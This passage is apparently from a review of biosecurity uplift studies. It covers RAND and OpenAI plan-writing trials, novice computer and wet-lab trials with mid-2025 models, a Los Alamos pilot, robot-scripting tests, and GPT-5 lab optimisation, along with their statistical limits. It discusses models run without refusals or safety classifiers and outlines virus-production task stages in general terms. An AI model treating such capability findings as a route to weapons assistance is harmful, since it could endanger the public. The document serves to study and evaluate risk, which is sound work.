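Developers have dealt with this uncertainty in different ways. Meta compared its model with others already available and released it because it generally scored no higher. This comparison can show that one more model adds little risk, but not whether the existing risk is acceptable. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on a product that can carry out tasks online, reports that the company applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause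 severe harm.

By 2026 Anthropic was making a stronger claim about its Mythos 5 model, which it treated as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could give well-resourced groups significant uplift. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5, a related model, to Opus 5, and that this leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research for now.

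## Whether better plans lead to success in the laboratory

In its comments to NIST, SecureBio relied on two studies from January 2024 that measured uplift directly, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI. Both compared written plans, and neither found a statistically significant effect (a difference too large to attribute to chance).

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 15 teams to play malicious groups and plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, four had one language model from summer 2023, and four had another from the same period. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points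 higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably mattered more than access to a model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without, and the students 0.25 points higher. Expertise may not explain the experts' larger gain, because OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

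One study had four teams in each condition and the other had 25 people, so both could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as conclusive.

Anthropic has also run trials with people before releasing models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) says that Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or statistics. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* says that Anthropic's later trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It also says that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

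Peppin and colleagues raised a broader objection, that the risk depends on a chain of steps and information is only an early one. An attacker would also need materials, specialist skills and a suitable laboratory, and they knew of no study that connected better access to information with success in the later steps. They concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk. That goes further than the evidence allows, since a small study can miss a real effect. But their point about the chain would hold even if the studies had found a large effect, because a good plan is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out.

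### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 came closer to testing that link. Both gave novices access to models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The novices did tasks on a computer in one trial and worked in a wet lab in the other.

The computer trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

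After statistical adjustment, novices with models answered correctly more than 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices without them. The paper describes those with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without models. The share of right answers was about three and a half times as high with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the expert average, while novices without them scored 5.1%.

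Novices using models did no better on one long virology task, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2% for novices without them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they think left less for a model to add. This result fits the objection that reconstructing a published protocol offers little uplift to someone who already has it, but the evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

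The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. Novices with models were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. A novice that sure of a wrong answer could waste days of laboratory work on it.

### Novices in a laboratory

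*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the laboratory trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use both language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

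The participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or technical help. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Together the tasks used harmless substitutes to imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

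The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models and five without completed all three. The last column of the table divides the success rate with models by the rate without, so a figure above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
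|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The best evidence of uplift comes from the task of growing cells. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap in their favour at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the models' favour. A two-sided test would have given a higher P value, further above the cut-off.

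Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant (P = 0.025). But this was a supporting analysis, and the researchers did not adjust for making several comparisons. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

### Why nine completions cannot settle the question

Only nine people finished the core tasks, and if two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

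The researchers had expected many more completions. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of those with them would finish. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is suggestive at best. The interval includes both a modest decrease in the chance of success and a large increase, but it makes a fourfold improvement on a typical task look unlikely.

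People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The steps are not independent, because someone who starts a task well counts again at every later step they reach, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, the result suggests that models helped novices get started and make progress, even if few of them finished.

The two trials' main figures, 4.16 and 1.42, can't be compared directly because the first is a ratio of odds and the second is a ratio of success rates. Measured in odds, the improvement in growing cells was about 1.8-fold, less than half the 4.16-fold improvement on computer tasks. Both trials used the same generation of models, so better models cannot explain the difference. But the participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from manual work.

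### Videos, text and wrong answers

Participants in both groups named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single language model. The researchers suggest that people may pick up tacit knowledge more easily from a demonstration than from text. This is plausible, but the survey only partly supports it. The internet-only group had no models to choose, and participants in the other group could split their votes among several. The group with access to models also used them more than any single website.

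Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Neither heavier use of models nor uploading more pictures predicted success at growing cells. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is one way to show a model what has gone wrong at the bench.

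A bad plan can hold people back before manual skill matters, as it did when they tried to assemble DNA. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for this task they also had to analyse sequences and recommend specific pieces of DNA and other materials, which they often got wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Novices had little basis for spotting the mistakes, which an expert might have caught.

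The trial also left out parts of the chain that Peppin and colleagues describe. The laboratory was already equipped, the materials were in stock, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through the whole process. These choices made the work easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But participants had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help. Models have also improved since, as the later virology scores show. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

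### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller trial shows how much the design of such studies can affect their results. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Over about three days, they had to put a gene into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to make a protein.

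Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The groups' results diverged on the second day, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and get them to make the protein.

Participants who failed could try again. The paper gives the final totals as four of five with the model and three of five without it. But it also reports that only one more person without the model succeeded on the second attempt, which would make that group's total two. The mistake matters in a trial this small because it halves the final gap between the groups, from two people to one.

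Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck. This let more people reach the later steps, but it may have hidden some of the model's effect by giving the internet-only group another source of advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that most people without a model could largely complete the work, which leaves little room to detect uplift.

In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, but they found it distracting and ended up relying on its text. It also gave instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down. The popularity of YouTube in the larger trial therefore does not mean that adding video to a chatbot would help, because a recording shows a person doing the task, while a chatbot may get the equipment wrong.

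Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should focus on how uplift happens rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. Detailed observation can find problems that a success rate would miss, such as the red buttons, but measuring the size of the uplift requires a comparison group large enough to separate the model's effect from differences between people. The larger trial randomly assigned participants and also tracked their progress step by step.

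### When robots or trained scientists do the work

A novice's lack of skill matters less if another person or a machine does the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) ran SecureBio's robot-coding test in a real laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of the robot's work surface, a description of where the materials were, and the instructions from a commercial kit for joining pieces of DNA. The model had to calculate the volumes and write the robot's code.

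A person tried each script on the robot and passed any error messages back to the model. Most errors were in the exact names of equipment or commands, and the model consistently corrected them after one error message. When a script ran without errors, the robot carried it out unchanged. All three experiments produced correctly assembled DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

This supports SecureBio's 2024 claim about robot scripts much better than BioPlanner does, but three successes is a small sample. A method that worked half the time would have a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. The kit also came with a test piece of DNA meant to work, and a person had set up the robot and knew what was in each well.

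Models did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the test. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because the models did not always check their code thoroughly in the simulator, whereas the laboratory team kept asking for corrections until the script ran. A model's score without feedback can therefore understate what it can do when someone relays the errors. That person needs little biological knowledge when the error message is clear, but a robot gives no error message if a tube contains the wrong liquid.

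In the simulated test, nine experts with biology and programming experience averaged 20% after up to five hours without AI, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in all ten runs. The experts may not have been familiar with this robot, so the result is better evidence of skill at writing code for it than of laboratory skill in general.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project in which OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, asked GPT-5 to improve a routine method for joining DNA and copying it in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 changes in each of five rounds. Trained scientists tested them by hand and returned the best results, which the model used to plan the next round. The scientists also tested 13 changes to the step that puts the DNA into bacteria.

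From the same amount of DNA, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method. Most of the gain came from a simple change to how the scientists prepared the bacteria, which alone improved results about 36-fold. A more original change, adding two proteins to the DNA-joining reaction, improved them 2.6-fold. The scientists repeated the final tests three times, and removing the added proteins reduced the benefit, which is good evidence that the proteins caused it.

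The project shows that a model can improve an experiment when it receives real results, which neither BioPlanner nor a written-plan study can test. The feedback mattered because many of the eight most promising changes to the DNA-joining reaction worked less well when the scientists retested them. A person who followed GPT-5's early suggestions could have chosen a poor one.

But the 79-fold gain does not measure uplift, because OpenAI did not give another team of scientists the same number of rounds without GPT-5. Nobody knows how much such a team would have improved the method. The gain also applies to only one set-up, and OpenAI does not expect the new DNA-joining reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes.

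OpenAI's partners also built a robot that could follow written instructions, and compared its results with people's on both the standard method and an early GPT-5 version of it. The GPT-5 version improved results by a similar factor for each, 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the people, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the people did. OpenAI suggests that more precise liquid handling, better temperature control and closer imitation of how people handle the cells could narrow the gap.
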